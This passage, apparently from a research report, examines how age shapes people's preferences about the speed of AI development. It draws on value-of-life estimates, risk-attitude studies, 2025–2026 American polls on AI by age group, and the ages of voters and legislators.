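Young people also have more working years left for growth to make up for an early loss. Suppose AI cuts everyone's wages by 20% at once but then raises wage growth from 2% to 4% a year. Wages would overtake their old path after about 12 years. At a 3% discount rate, a 25-year-old's lifetime earnings would rise by about 18%, while a 60-year-old's would fall by 16%. Everyone under about 42 would gain. This result depends on growth raising wages, as it does in Yango's model but not in Sachs and Kotlikoff's.

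Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and courses, from tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. In the payroll data so far, young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment has grown faster in those that depend on tacit knowledge. These findings do not fit the theory that AI makes old skills worthless. Current AI seems to substitute mainly for what a new graduate knows, which would give older workers little reason to oppose it.

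Experience may protect some workers less than others. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs extends up to age 30. More capable AI could also learn much of what people now learn on the job. A 55-year-old manager would then lose the advantage of experience, their most valuable asset, with little time to replace it, and might come to oppose rapid progress, as Krusell and Ríos-Rull predict.

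If AI made experience worthless while raising profits, a 60-year-old worker could want to slow it down, while a retired 80-year-old shareholder, with no skills to protect in the job market, could want to speed it up. Economic interests might then divide older workers from retirees as sharply as they divide the old from the young.

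## Choices and experiments on the value of life at different ages

In Bostrom's timing model, and in Jones's equations applied to individuals, people with fewer years left usually accept a larger risk in return for extra life. Real choices and surveys give some idea of whether people think this way about their own lives and other people's.

### What workers accept for dangerous jobs

Economists can estimate how much people value their own safety from how much more employers pay for dangerous work. Aldy and Viscusi (2008), in *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects*, matched records of deaths at work, by industry and age group, to the wages of full-time American workers aged 18 to 62. They compared the pay of otherwise similar workers who faced different risks.

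In 2000, workers aged 35 to 44 earned about $97 more a year for each extra 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, which implies a value of a statistical life of $9.7 million at that age.

| Age | Extra yearly pay for a 1-in-100,000 risk | Value of a statistical life (2000 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | $37 | $3.7 million |
| 25–34 | $94 | $9.4 million |
| 35–44 | $97 | $9.7 million |
| 45–54 | $81 | $8.1 million |
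| 55–62 | $34 | $3.4 million |

The value workers place on their lives rises and falls over a working life, much as their spending does. It would be highest for the youngest workers if it depended only on years left, but young workers have little money and can't easily borrow against their future earnings, so they accept danger for less pay.

These figures mix age effects with cohort effects, because people born later expect to earn more over their lives and will pay more for safety. Aldy and Viscusi separated the two by following each birth-year group through eight annual surveys. The adjusted value is $3.4 million at 18, peaks at $7.8 million at 46, and falls to $5.1 million at 62, compared with $1.7 million without the adjustment.

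Between ages 46 and 62, the adjusted value falls by about 35%, close to the fall in remaining life expectancy. Over those years, people seem to value their lives roughly in proportion to the time they have left. But the value is one-third lower at 18 than at 62, even though an 18-year-old has almost three times as many years left.

The estimates are imprecise. For workers aged 45 to 54, the estimated value was $1.8 million in 1993 and $8.1 million in 2000, and attitudes to death probably did not change that much in seven years. The data also stop at age 62, so they do not cover retired people, who have the fewest years left.

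### Surveys of people in their eighties and nineties

To learn how much older people value a lower risk of death, researchers have to ask them what they would pay for it. *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) describes a survey by Blomquist and colleagues about asthma treatments that would lower the chance of death. In 2022 dollars, the answers implied a value of a statistical life of $9.4 million at age 66, $4.9 million at 85 and $2.3 million at 92.

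The value of life falls by about half between 66 and 85, while remaining life expectancy falls by about two-thirds. An 85-year-old therefore values each remaining year at roughly $800,000, compared with about $500,000 for a 66-year-old. People may value their last few years more because they have so few left.

Old people would be more cautious than a count of years implies if the survey values measure what their remaining years are worth to them. Suppose AI could give an 85-year-old the remaining life expectancy of a 66-year-old, but might kill them immediately. Counting only years, they should accept a risk of death of up to about 66%. Using the survey values, the limit is 48%.

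The same method gives an absurd answer for younger people. On Aldy and Viscusi's figures, an 18-year-old's life has less than half the value of a 46-year-old's, so a 46-year-old would lose by gaining an 18-year-old's remaining life expectancy. The value of a statistical life depends on what people can afford as well as on how much they want to live.

Another American survey, on preventive health care, gives the models some support. *Two types of age effects in the demand for reductions in mortality* reports that people expect to benefit more from avoiding health risks late in life than from avoiding them sooner. But older respondents expect to gain less than younger ones from lower risks at any given future age.

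### Hospital patients who would not trade time for health

The models also assume that better health would make later years more valuable. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) asked 414 patients aged 80 or older in four American teaching hospitals to choose between a year in their current health and a shorter time in excellent health.

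On average, the patients valued a year in their current health as much as 9.7 months in excellent health. Only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, but 69% would give up at most one month of the year in exchange for excellent health. Another 6% would have traded the whole year for two weeks or less of excellent health.

Relatives and others who made decisions for the patients overestimated how much time the patients would give up. One in five underestimated the value the patient placed on current life by the equivalent of at least three months a year. The survivors would give up even less time when Tsevat and colleagues asked them again a year later.

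Tsevat suspected that people adapt to illnesses they would once have thought unbearable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*. If so, young people who imagine being 80 may overestimate how desperate they would be for a cure.

The patients' answers imply that excellent health would make a year about 23% better on average, far less than the doubling in some of the earlier examples. For an average 80-year-old offered ten extra years of life, with all their remaining years in excellent health, a 23% improvement would raise the break-even risk from 52% to 61%. A doubling would raise it to 76%.

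The study does not show how the patients would feel about a gamble that might lengthen their lives. Someone who won't give up a month of life may badly want ten more years, but may also be unwilling to risk the years they have. Patients who would trade the least time were more likely to want resuscitation and other measures to prolong life, so many of them would probably welcome a treatment for ageing if it were safe. The sample also excluded patients who were too ill or confused to answer.

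### Willingness to take risks

People generally describe themselves as more cautious as they get older. *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2015) used 120,837 answers from a German survey that asked people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and 35,173 sets of answers from Dutch people about risky investments. In both countries, willingness to take risks fell steadily until about age 65 and then more slowly.

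Dohmen and colleagues followed people over several years and controlled for birth year and economic growth, so the decline looks like an age effect. In a separate German sample, they also controlled for how far ahead people think when making decisions, and the decline was almost unchanged. Having fewer years left therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the decline, although most of the people they studied were under 60.

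The same decline appears in most of the world. *Propensity for Risk Taking Across the Life Span and Around the Globe* covers 147,118 people in 77 countries. According to the Max Planck Society's *Poverty and hardship increase risk-taking in old age*, they rated how much they resembled someone adventurous who takes risks, and old people in poorer and harsher countries were more willing to take risks.

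But what people say about themselves may not match what they do. *Aging and Economic Preferences* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments in which 39,832 people chose between safe and risky sums of money. The correlation between age and risk-taking was −0.02, which is too small to matter and could easily be zero.

Tisdall, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of Age Differences in Risk Preference, Impulsivity, and Self-Control*, studied 148 people aged 16 to 81. Older participants described themselves as more cautious, and people who knew them agreed, but choices in experimental tasks mostly did not differ by age.

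The effect of age on risk taking may depend on whether people can lose something. *Risk Taking for Potential Reward Decreases across the Lifespan* describes an app-based game in which players chose between a sure number of points and a gamble. Older players gambled less than younger players when they could only win, but about as often when they could also lose. Launching superintelligence would be a gamble with possible losses too, though losing points in a game is very different from losing one's life.

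Health is a closer comparison than money. Patients and staff in *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings* were more cautious about health than about money. In *General healthcare preferences for people aged 50 and over in England*, Steel, Zaninotto and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey from 2016 and 2017 in which about 6,100 people answered questions about medical treatment on a scale from 0 to 10.

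After allowing for illness, education and other differences, people aged 75 and over scored 0.47 points higher than those aged 50 to 64 on wanting to avoid the risks of treatment, and 0.76 points higher on refusing experimental treatments. These differences are small compared with the variation among people of the same age, but they count against the idea that people with less time left are more willing to take risks.

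Serious illness had the opposite effect. People with cancer scored 1.04 points lower on avoiding risk than people without it, and people with heart disease scored 0.75 points lower. This fits Bostrom's prediction that sick people should be more willing to take risks. A particular illness may make death feel closer than reaching 75 does. If so, a 50-year-old with cancer may want fast medical progress more than a healthy 80-year-old does.

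### Whose lives people would save

When people choose between strangers, they strongly favour the young. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, asked Americans by telephone to choose between two medical programmes that cost the same. One would save 200 younger people, and the other a number of 60-year-olds that varied between interviews. The table shows the results from a 1991 national survey.

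| 60-year-olds the other programme would save | Chose to save 200 20-year-olds | Chose to save 200 40-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 92% |
| 400 | 85% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 48% | 39% |
| 6,000 | 40% | 40% |

The typical respondent valued one 20-year-old as much as seven or eight 60-year-olds, one 30-year-old as much as eleven, and one 40-year-old as much as seven. The figure may be highest for 30-year-olds because people that age are often raising children.

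Differences in remaining life expectancy can't explain such large ratios. At current US death rates, a 20-year-old has about 2.5 times as many years left as a 60-year-old, and a 40-year-old has about 1.7 times as many. Some people may also have followed a simple rule of saving the young, since 40% chose to save 200 younger people over 6,000 older ones.

Old and young respondents gave much the same answers. If older people only wanted to protect their own age group, they should have favoured the 60-year-olds more than young people did. This suggests that many older people would give up something for the young, at least when the choice is hypothetical.

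Respondents' age made more difference when Cropper and colleagues asked them to choose between a programme that would save 100 lives now and one that would save more lives later. The typical respondent thought saving one person today was worth as much as saving six people 25 years from now, and older respondents gave more weight to the present.

That result fits the models, because older people are less likely to be alive when the later benefits arrive. But self-interest does not seem to have been the main reason people gave. Of those who always chose to save lives now, only about 7% said the life they saved might be their own or a relative's. More said that people should live one day at a time, or that better technology would save future lives anyway.

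The Moral Machine, an online experiment, tested the preference for the young on a far larger scale. Visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes failed. In a 2018 paper, Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an elderly one. Only the preferences for humans over animals and for saving more lives were about as strong.

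The preference was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries that included Japan and stronger in a group that included much of Latin America. The visitors chose to take part and many were young, educated men, so the averages don't represent whole populations. The scenarios also stated who would die, but nobody can know in advance whom a launch or a delay would kill.

### The "senior discount" of 2003

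Older Americans reacted very differently when their government put a lower price on their lives. In studies of the Clear Skies plan to reduce air pollution, the US Environmental Protection Agency included a calculation that valued each death avoided at $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million for those over 70, according to Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003).

The 37% reduction came from a British survey. Kniesner and Viscusi argue that the survey was a poor basis for American policy, because incomes, pensions and health insurance differ between the countries and not all of its estimates showed a clear effect of age. They also report that people over 65 accounted for 76% of the deaths the plan would prevent. Applying the reduction to all of them would cut the total value of the lives saved by about 28%.

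In April and May 2003, the EPA held public meetings in six cities about how pollution affects older people. Many attendees wanted to talk about the discount instead. In Los Angeles, protesters wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*.

John Graham, the White House official in charge of reviewing regulations, replied that other calculations gave older people's years a higher value. In recent rules, each year of life counted as $273,000 for people over 65 and $172,000 for younger people. Even so, an 80-year-old's remaining life would be worth about $2.6 million and a 40-year-old's about $7.1 million, if future years are not discounted.

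Christine Todd Whitman, who ran EPA, announced on 7 May that the agency would stop using the discount. Graham admitted technical problems with the formula but defended the general approach, according to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* (2003). According to EPA's *Public Listening Sessions*, his office then told agencies not to adjust the value of a statistical life for age because the evidence was mixed.

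Public anger and weak evidence therefore counted against the discount. The protesters were not a representative sample, so their objections don't contradict Cropper's finding that old people favour saving the young. But people may be willing to put the young first in an imagined emergency and still object when officials treat their own deaths as less important.

In its 2023 estimates of the harm from greenhouse gases, EPA valued lives in proportion to the years people had left. Kniesner and Viscusi calculate that this valued a life at $18.6 million at age 20, $7.2 million at 60 and $2.8 million at 80. The figure for a 20-year-old is about three times what the labour-market evidence supports. They prefer using one value for everyone in most cases.

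### From individual risks to a shared one

A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay risks only their own life. An AI catastrophe would kill their family too, and nobody could opt out of the risk. A grandmother might therefore accept a 20% risk of death from an experimental treatment but oppose the launch of an AI system that carried the same risk. Researchers could not detect that difference from her wages or her answers to questions about her own health.

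A survey could directly measure how much people care about the others at risk. Researchers could ask people of every age what chance of death they would accept for ten more healthy years, first if only they would die and then if everyone would, and compare the two answers. Randomly varying the number of years and the size of the risk would also show whether people were paying attention to the numbers, since some of Cropper's respondents may not have been.

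The experiments on saving strangers are more useful for asking what risk people would think acceptable for society. In the earlier example, faster AI brings a treatment in 10 years instead of 15. An extra 266 of every 1,000 80-year-olds would live to receive it, but only an extra 7 of every 1,000 20-year-olds. In a group with 1,000 people of each age, 1,428 would receive it instead of 1,155.

If every life counts equally, and all that matters is how many people live to receive the treatment, the extra speed would be worth up to a 19% risk of killing everyone at once. If each young life counts as much as seven old ones, the limit falls to about 4%. Cropper's ratio was for 60-year-olds, so the weight for 80-year-olds could differ. If old people also give young lives more weight, many of them may want society to move more slowly than would be best for themselves.

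## Surveys of what each age group thinks about AI and its speed

American polls from 2025 and 2026 show no consistent age gap in views on the pace of AI. Older people were more in favor of going slowly in some polls, and younger people were in another. In the largest poll, age made almost no difference. If people judged the pace only by its effect on the length of their own lives, older people would usually want AI to develop faster than younger people would, and fewer of them should say it is developing too fast, but the polls don't consistently show this.

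### Whether AI is moving too fast

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) write in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or over, as the theory predicts, but the article does not give the size of the gap. Democrats and Republicans differed by 22 percentage points.

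Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found almost no difference by age in views on the pace of AI. In every age group, between 61% and 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*).

Other polls suggest the opposite of the theory. In a YouGov (2026) poll on 9–11 May, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) found that 28% of people under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of those aged 45 and over.

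In a Harris poll of 2,123 adults in May 2025, 91% of Baby Boomers (born 1946 to 1964) wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", according to AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025). So did 77% of Generation X, 63% of Millennials and 74% of Gen Z (born from 1997 on). The wording probably raised all these figures, since few people would object to getting something right.

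Part of the disagreement may come from how the polls treated people with no opinion. Pew's respondents could say they were not sure, while the three answers in YouGov's poll of 9–11 May may add up to 100%, which would leave out people who were not sure. Older people are more often unsure about AI. When Pew asked whether AI would be good or bad for society, 21% of people aged 65 and over were not sure, compared with 8% of those under 30. If the same shares were unsure about speed, and 63% of each group said AI was advancing too quickly, the figures among people with an opinion would be 80% for the older group and 68% for the younger, close to YouGov's.

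That can't explain the AP-NORC result, because almost everyone in that poll gave an opinion too. The date may matter, since young people's views of AI were getting worse during 2026. The recruiting method may also matter. YouGov surveys people who sign up for a paid panel, whereas NORC recruits at random, and young people who volunteer may not be typical of their age group.

Very few people in the polls want AI to speed up. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 2% of Pew's respondents thought it was advancing too slowly. People aged 65 and over make up a little under a quarter of American adults, so even if everyone who gave that answer was in this age group, only about one in ten older people would have given it. By the same reasoning, the limit in the AP-NORC poll is about a quarter of people aged 60 and over. Some who call the pace "about right"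 may be content with fast progress, but no large group of older Americans wants AI to move faster.

### How much each age group uses AI

Younger people use AI far more than older people. In Pew's February survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots such as ChatGPT, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. About a third of people under 50 used them every day, but only 7% of the oldest group did. The oldest group is starting to catch up, since only 12% of them used chatbots in 2024.

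Yet young adults were also the most pessimistic about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. Young adults were about as likely to say that chatbots hurt their creativity (20%) as that chatbots helped it (25%).

People who use AI heavily usually have a better opinion of it. In a survey of about 1,300 adults in June and July 2026, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Young people are more negative than older people despite using AI more, so something other than unfamiliarity must explain their views.

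Some young people may use AI only because they have to. In *Gen Z Is Turning Against AI in an Incredible Way* (Tangermann, 2026), a woman who left a Silicon Valley job over ethical concerns describes friends in computer science as "essentially mandated to use it". Growth in AI use among Gen Z has also slowed. *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (Walton Family Foundation, 2026) reports a Gallup survey finding that 51% of Gen Z used AI at least weekly in early 2026, up only four points in a year.

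### General worry about AI

The longest-running American data on worry about AI by age come from a question Pew has asked every year since 2021. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). The latest survey covered 3,488 adults in June 2026. The table shows the share who felt more concerned than excited, using figures from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

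| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Until 2024, worry about AI rose with age. The oldest group was then 20 points more worried than the youngest, but by 2026 the gap had shrunk to four points, small enough that McClain and Park describe the two groups as level. The share of adults under 30 who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, it fell from 11% to 4%.

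Reports in August 2026 that Generation X was the least worried about AI were based on these figures. *This Is the Only Generation That Isn't Totally Freaked Out by AI* (Prada, 2026) described Gen X as "cool with it". But only 8% of people aged 50 to 64 were more excited than concerned, and nearly half were more concerned. That age group also excludes members of Generation X born in the late 1970s and includes the youngest Baby Boomers.

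Generation X was about as concerned about AI as the generations on either side of it in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 78% in Gen Z, 81% among Millennials, 79% in Generation X and 82% among Baby Boomers. It was lowest, at 72%, in the Silent Generation, born from 1928 to 1945.

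Only 20% of that generation were excited about AI, compared with 35% of Gen Z, so enthusiasm doesn't seem to explain their lower concern. Half said they knew hardly anything about AI. The Quinnipiac poll found more concern among people who knew more about it, so some of the oldest respondents may be less concerned because they have paid it little attention.

Gallup surveyed 1,572 members of Gen Z, some still at school, between 24 February and 4 March 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026). The share who said AI made them feel hopeful fell from 27% a year earlier to 18%, and the share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%, as Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) reports. Over the same year, the share who felt angry rose nine points to 31%, and the share who felt anxious stayed about the same, at 42%, according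 to Boston 25 News (2026).

Gallup surveyed only Gen Z, so its results show a change over time but can't be used to compare generations. Pew's figures suggest that the change is real and larger among young people than among people over 30.

Polls differ on whether younger or older people are more pessimistic about AI. In YouGov's early May poll, 33% of adults under 30 were optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, the highest share of any age group. The lowest was 19%, among people aged 45 to 64. Pessimists outnumbered optimists in every age group.

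### Fear of catastrophe or loss of control

General concern about AI is a poor measure of the danger weighed against longer life in the models, because people can worry about AI without expecting it to kill anyone. Surveys report fear of catastrophe by age much less often than general worry. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers, but the published reports do not compare ages.

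The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked Americans about AI that could match experts or surpass all humans. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. This question is closer to the choice in Bostrom's timing model than a question about AI in daily life would be, but an overall figure can't show whether 25-year-olds and 80-year-olds would choose differently.

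Quinnipiac asked a related question about control, whether the military should use AI to select targets, and reported the answers by generation. Gen Z opposed this by 69% to 24%, while the Silent Generation supported it by 47% to 32%. This is one of the widest age gaps in any of these polls, but different attitudes towards the military probably explain much of it. Gen Z was also the only generation with a clear majority against the military using AI for surveillance, which carries less risk of machines escaping human control.

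### Support for regulation or a slowdown

Support for more regulation is high at every age. In both surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. It also asked whether people would support or oppose new data centres in their area.

| Answer | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
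| Too little regulation, February–March | 70% | 57% | 65% | 73% |
| Too little regulation, June–July | 74% | 64% | 67% | 70% |
| Oppose data centres, February–March | 58% | 52% | 45% | 41% |
| Oppose data centres, June–July | 70% | 60% | 58% | 57% |

The youngest and oldest groups gave almost the same answers on regulation, and people aged 30 to 49 were the least likely to want more of it. Each survey had just over 200 people in the youngest group and fewer than 300 in the oldest, so differences of less than about 11 percentage points between those two groups could be due to chance.

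Age groups differ more clearly on data centres, which hold the computers that companies need to train and run AI. Blocking enough of them would slow AI's development. Young people opposed them most in both surveys, as the theory predicts, but opponents usually have local reasons. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% of opponents mentioned electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise.

The gap between older and younger people's views on data centres is also unstable. In about four months, opposition among people aged 65 and over rose by 16 points and support fell from 33% to 17%, a shift too fast for changes in life expectancy to explain.

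Respondents strongly favor caution when a survey question offers only two choices. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Older voters might have answered differently if the reason given for speed had been a treatment for Alzheimer's disease.

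### The reasons young people give

Young critics mostly talk about jobs, education, thinking skills and the environment. The Annenberg surveys asked people to predict AI's effect on 13 areas of life over ten years. The table shows the share who expected a negative effect on ten of those areas. The figures for utility bills, the creative arts, the economy, mental health and medical research come from the first survey, and the rest from the second.

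| Area | 18–29 | 65 and over | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 67% | 35% | 32 points |
| Household utility bills | 53% | 25% | 28 points |
| Education and skills | 51% | 29% | 22 points |
| Creative arts | 53% | 32% | 21 points |
| Accuracy of online news | 63% | 43% | 20 points |
| Jobs | 69% | 50% | 19 points |
| The economy | 45% | 29% | 16 points |
| Medical research | 25% | 9% | 16 points |
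| Mental health | 53% | 41% | 12 points |
| Privacy | 72% | 64% | 8 points |

Of the ten areas on the list, young and old people differed most on the environment. But young people were more negative about all ten, even medical research, so a general dislike of AI may affect all their answers. The list didn't include human extinction or loss of control, so the survey can't show how many young people worry about those risks, though it does show that they have many other objections to AI.

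Gallup's Gen Z respondents were worried about their thinking skills and their careers. Among those who had left school, 83% thought it at least somewhat likely that using AI to finish tasks faster would make learning harder in future, as did 74% of pupils still at school. Tangermann describes similar concerns among young critics, who complained about jobs, pollution from data centres and AI in universities, but not about extinction.

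Students at some US graduation ceremonies booed remarks about AI in May 2026. McClain and Park link to Associated Press coverage that connects the booing with graduates' anxiety. Some graduates felt strongly enough to interrupt a ceremony, but the booing doesn't show how many of the others agreed with them.

Poll results differ on whether young people are the most pessimistic about jobs. Quinnipiac found that 81% of Gen Z thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, compared with 57% of the Silent Generation. In Pew's June survey, 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. People aged 65 and over were the least likely to agree, at 63%. But in a May survey of 2,064 adults that CBS News (2026) conducted with YouGov, younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses.

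How much people worry about losing work to AI depends on whether they have a job. In Annenberg's first survey, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 29% of those under 30 and 8% of those aged 65 and over, most of whom were not working. Young people may also have seen the effects around them. In a poll by Axios and Generation Lab, 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI, according to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026). Many of them may be wrong, since the payroll data show that employers have cut back on hiring young people more than they have dismissed them.

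### Whether older people think about medicine

Older people are more likely than young people to expect AI to help medicine. In Annenberg's first survey, 63% of people aged 65 and over thought AI would have a positive effect on medical research and discoveries, compared with 43% of those under 30. Medical research was the only one of the survey's 13 areas in which Americans as a whole expected more good than harm.

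Many of these older optimists still wanted more regulation. In the same survey, 73% of people aged 65 and over thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Since 63% were optimists, at least 36% of the age group must have held both views. They may think regulation would not delay new treatments, or that other dangers matter more.

Older people also don't seem to expect much for themselves. In a February Pew survey, only 17% of people aged 65 and over said AI would affect them personally in a positive way over the next 20 years, compared with 20% of adults under 30 and 26% of people aged 30 to 49. Another 29% of the oldest group were not sure. An 80-year-old might reasonably expect great medical discoveries but not expect to live long enough to benefit from them.

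If older people don't expect a large benefit to reach them in time, they have no selfish reason to hurry. Their answers would then be consistent with narrow self-interest, based on more modest forecasts than Amodei's.

The three members of the public whom Ortutay and Sanders quote are aged 53, 58 and 62, and none of them mentions medicine. The 62-year-old says the speed of AI "doesn't really bother me" because AI will keep progressing anyway. The 58-year-old, a truck driver, worries most about losing his job, then brings up the film *Terminator*. Three interviews can't represent a generation, but they show that people have reasons for accepting or disliking AI's speed that are unrelated to living longer.

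People also view medical AI less favourably when asked about treatment instead of research. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% thought AI would do more harm than good in health care and 43% thought the reverse. In CBS News (2026), 71% of adults said AI companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, but 78% said the companies were trying to replace human workers.

### Other countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed.

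These averages are weak evidence about conflict between generations, because a country could be relaxed about AI overall and still have a wide gap between old and young. Comparing the age gaps would be more useful. Life expectancy at a given age is similar in most rich countries, so if the years people have left shaped their opinions, old and young should differ in roughly the same way in each. If the old favored faster AI more than the young did in one of these countries and less in another, local politics or job markets would be a better explanation.

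### Age, generation or events

A single poll can't separate age effects from cohort effects, because people of the same age were all born at about the same time. If today's young people distrust AI because it arrived as they were finishing school and looking for work, they may distrust it all their lives.

Pew's six years of repeated surveys rule out some explanations for young adults' growing concern about AI. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. Only about a sixth of that group turned 30 and were replaced by new 18-year-olds in those two years. This turnover could explain the rise only if almost all the newcomers were more concerned than excited and almost none of those who left had been. Most of the increase must therefore come from people who changed their minds.

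Ageing by two years can't explain it either, because a 24-year-old and a 26-year-old have nearly the same life expectancy. The most likely cause is something that happened in those years, such as a harder job market for graduates or the spread of AI in schools and offices. It affected age groups differently, since concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell nine points over the same period.

Of the people who answered Annenberg's first survey, 93% also answered the second, so individuals' answers can be compared over time. Their opinions changed considerably in four months. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. The share of adults under 30 who expected a negative impact fell from 53% to 47%, which could be due to chance, so this panel doesn't confirm the steep rise in Pew's figures.

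Six years of results are far short of the fifty that Pew recommends for telling age and cohort effects apart. The question would also have to mean the same thing to respondents throughout that period. To most respondents in 2021, before ChatGPT, "AI" meant something quite different from what it means now, and its meaning may change again by 2040.

### How well the polls test the theory

The theory poorly predicts what people tell pollsters. Only the AP-NORC poll found the predicted age difference on speed, while both YouGov polls and the Harris poll found the opposite. Older people's greater hopes for medicine fit one step of the argument, but those hopes have not led many of them to ask for faster AI.

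The polls are a weak test of whether old and young people have opposed interests. Most of their questions were about AI in general, which respondents could take to mean chatbots, fake videos or self-driving trucks, whereas the models concern the launch of a superintelligence that might kill everyone or restore youth. A person could want fewer chatbots in schools and still want laboratories to hurry towards a cure for ageing.

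The usual age groups are also too broad. The 65-and-over group includes both healthy 66-year-olds and 90-year-olds, who have very different stakes in a treatment ten years away. A poll of 1,400 adults would typically include only about 75 people aged 80 or over, so the margin of error for that group would be at least 11 points either way.

Pollsters could test the theory more directly by randomly splitting a large sample, with extra people in their seventies and eighties, into two halves. They would ask one half whether AI development should slow down. They would ask the other half the same question but add that slowing down would delay treatments for the diseases of old age by ten years. If people care about AI's effect on their own lifespan, the added sentence should reduce support for a slowdown much more among the old than among the young.

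## Elections, the age of decision-makers and past policy

Voters are older on average than the adult population that opinion polls try to represent. If older people wanted faster AI for the sake of their own health, elections could give them disproportionate influence over its pace.

### How old voters and leaders are

The table compares the United States with Japan and Germany, two democracies with older populations. It uses official statistics for the American and Japanese elections of 2024 and the German election of 2025. The median ages of adults and voters are estimates from population and turnout figures, so they could be off by a year or two.

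| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age of residents | 39 | about 50 | about 45 |
| Median age of adults | 48 | 55 | 52 |
| Median age of actual voters | 52 | 58 | 55 |
| Turnout of young adults | 48% (18–24) | 35% (20s) | over 75% (early 20s) |
| Turnout of older people | 75% (65 and over) | 68% (60s) | over 80% (60s) |
| Age of present or recent leader on taking office | 78 (Trump) | 64 (Takaichi) | 69 (Merz) |

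In the United States, the median voter is older than the median resident mostly because children can't vote. Leaving out children raises the median age from 39 to 48, and differences in citizenship and turnout add about four more years. In midterm elections, when fewer young people vote, the median voter is in their mid-fifties.

About 49 million people aged 18 to 29 could vote in the 2026 midterms (Stetkiewicz and Searles, *49 Million Young People Will Be Eligible to Vote*, 2026). Only 27% of them, or about 13 million, did (Fortune, *Gen Z voters broke for Democrats 66% to 31% in the midterms*, 2026). If two-thirds of people aged 65 and over voted, as in the 2022 midterms, they cast about 40 million votes, roughly three times as many as people under 30.

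American legislators are older still, with a median age of 57.5 in the House of Representatives and 64.7 in the Senate when the present Congress first met in January 2025. The average member of Germany's parliament is about 47, younger than the median German voter, so an old electorate doesn't always choose old representatives.

A legislator's age may affect which problems get attention. In a 2018 study of the US Congress, James Curry and Matthew Haydon found that older members were more likely to introduce bills on issues affecting older people, especially issues that received little public attention. The finding does not show how older members would vote on AI, which affects every age group and receives much more attention.

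### What a median voter might choose

The median-voter model shows how the age of the electorate could affect policy. Suppose people vote on how long to delay the launch of superintelligence, and each prefers delays closer to their own ideal. The ideal delay of the voter in the middle then beats any other in a simple majority vote.

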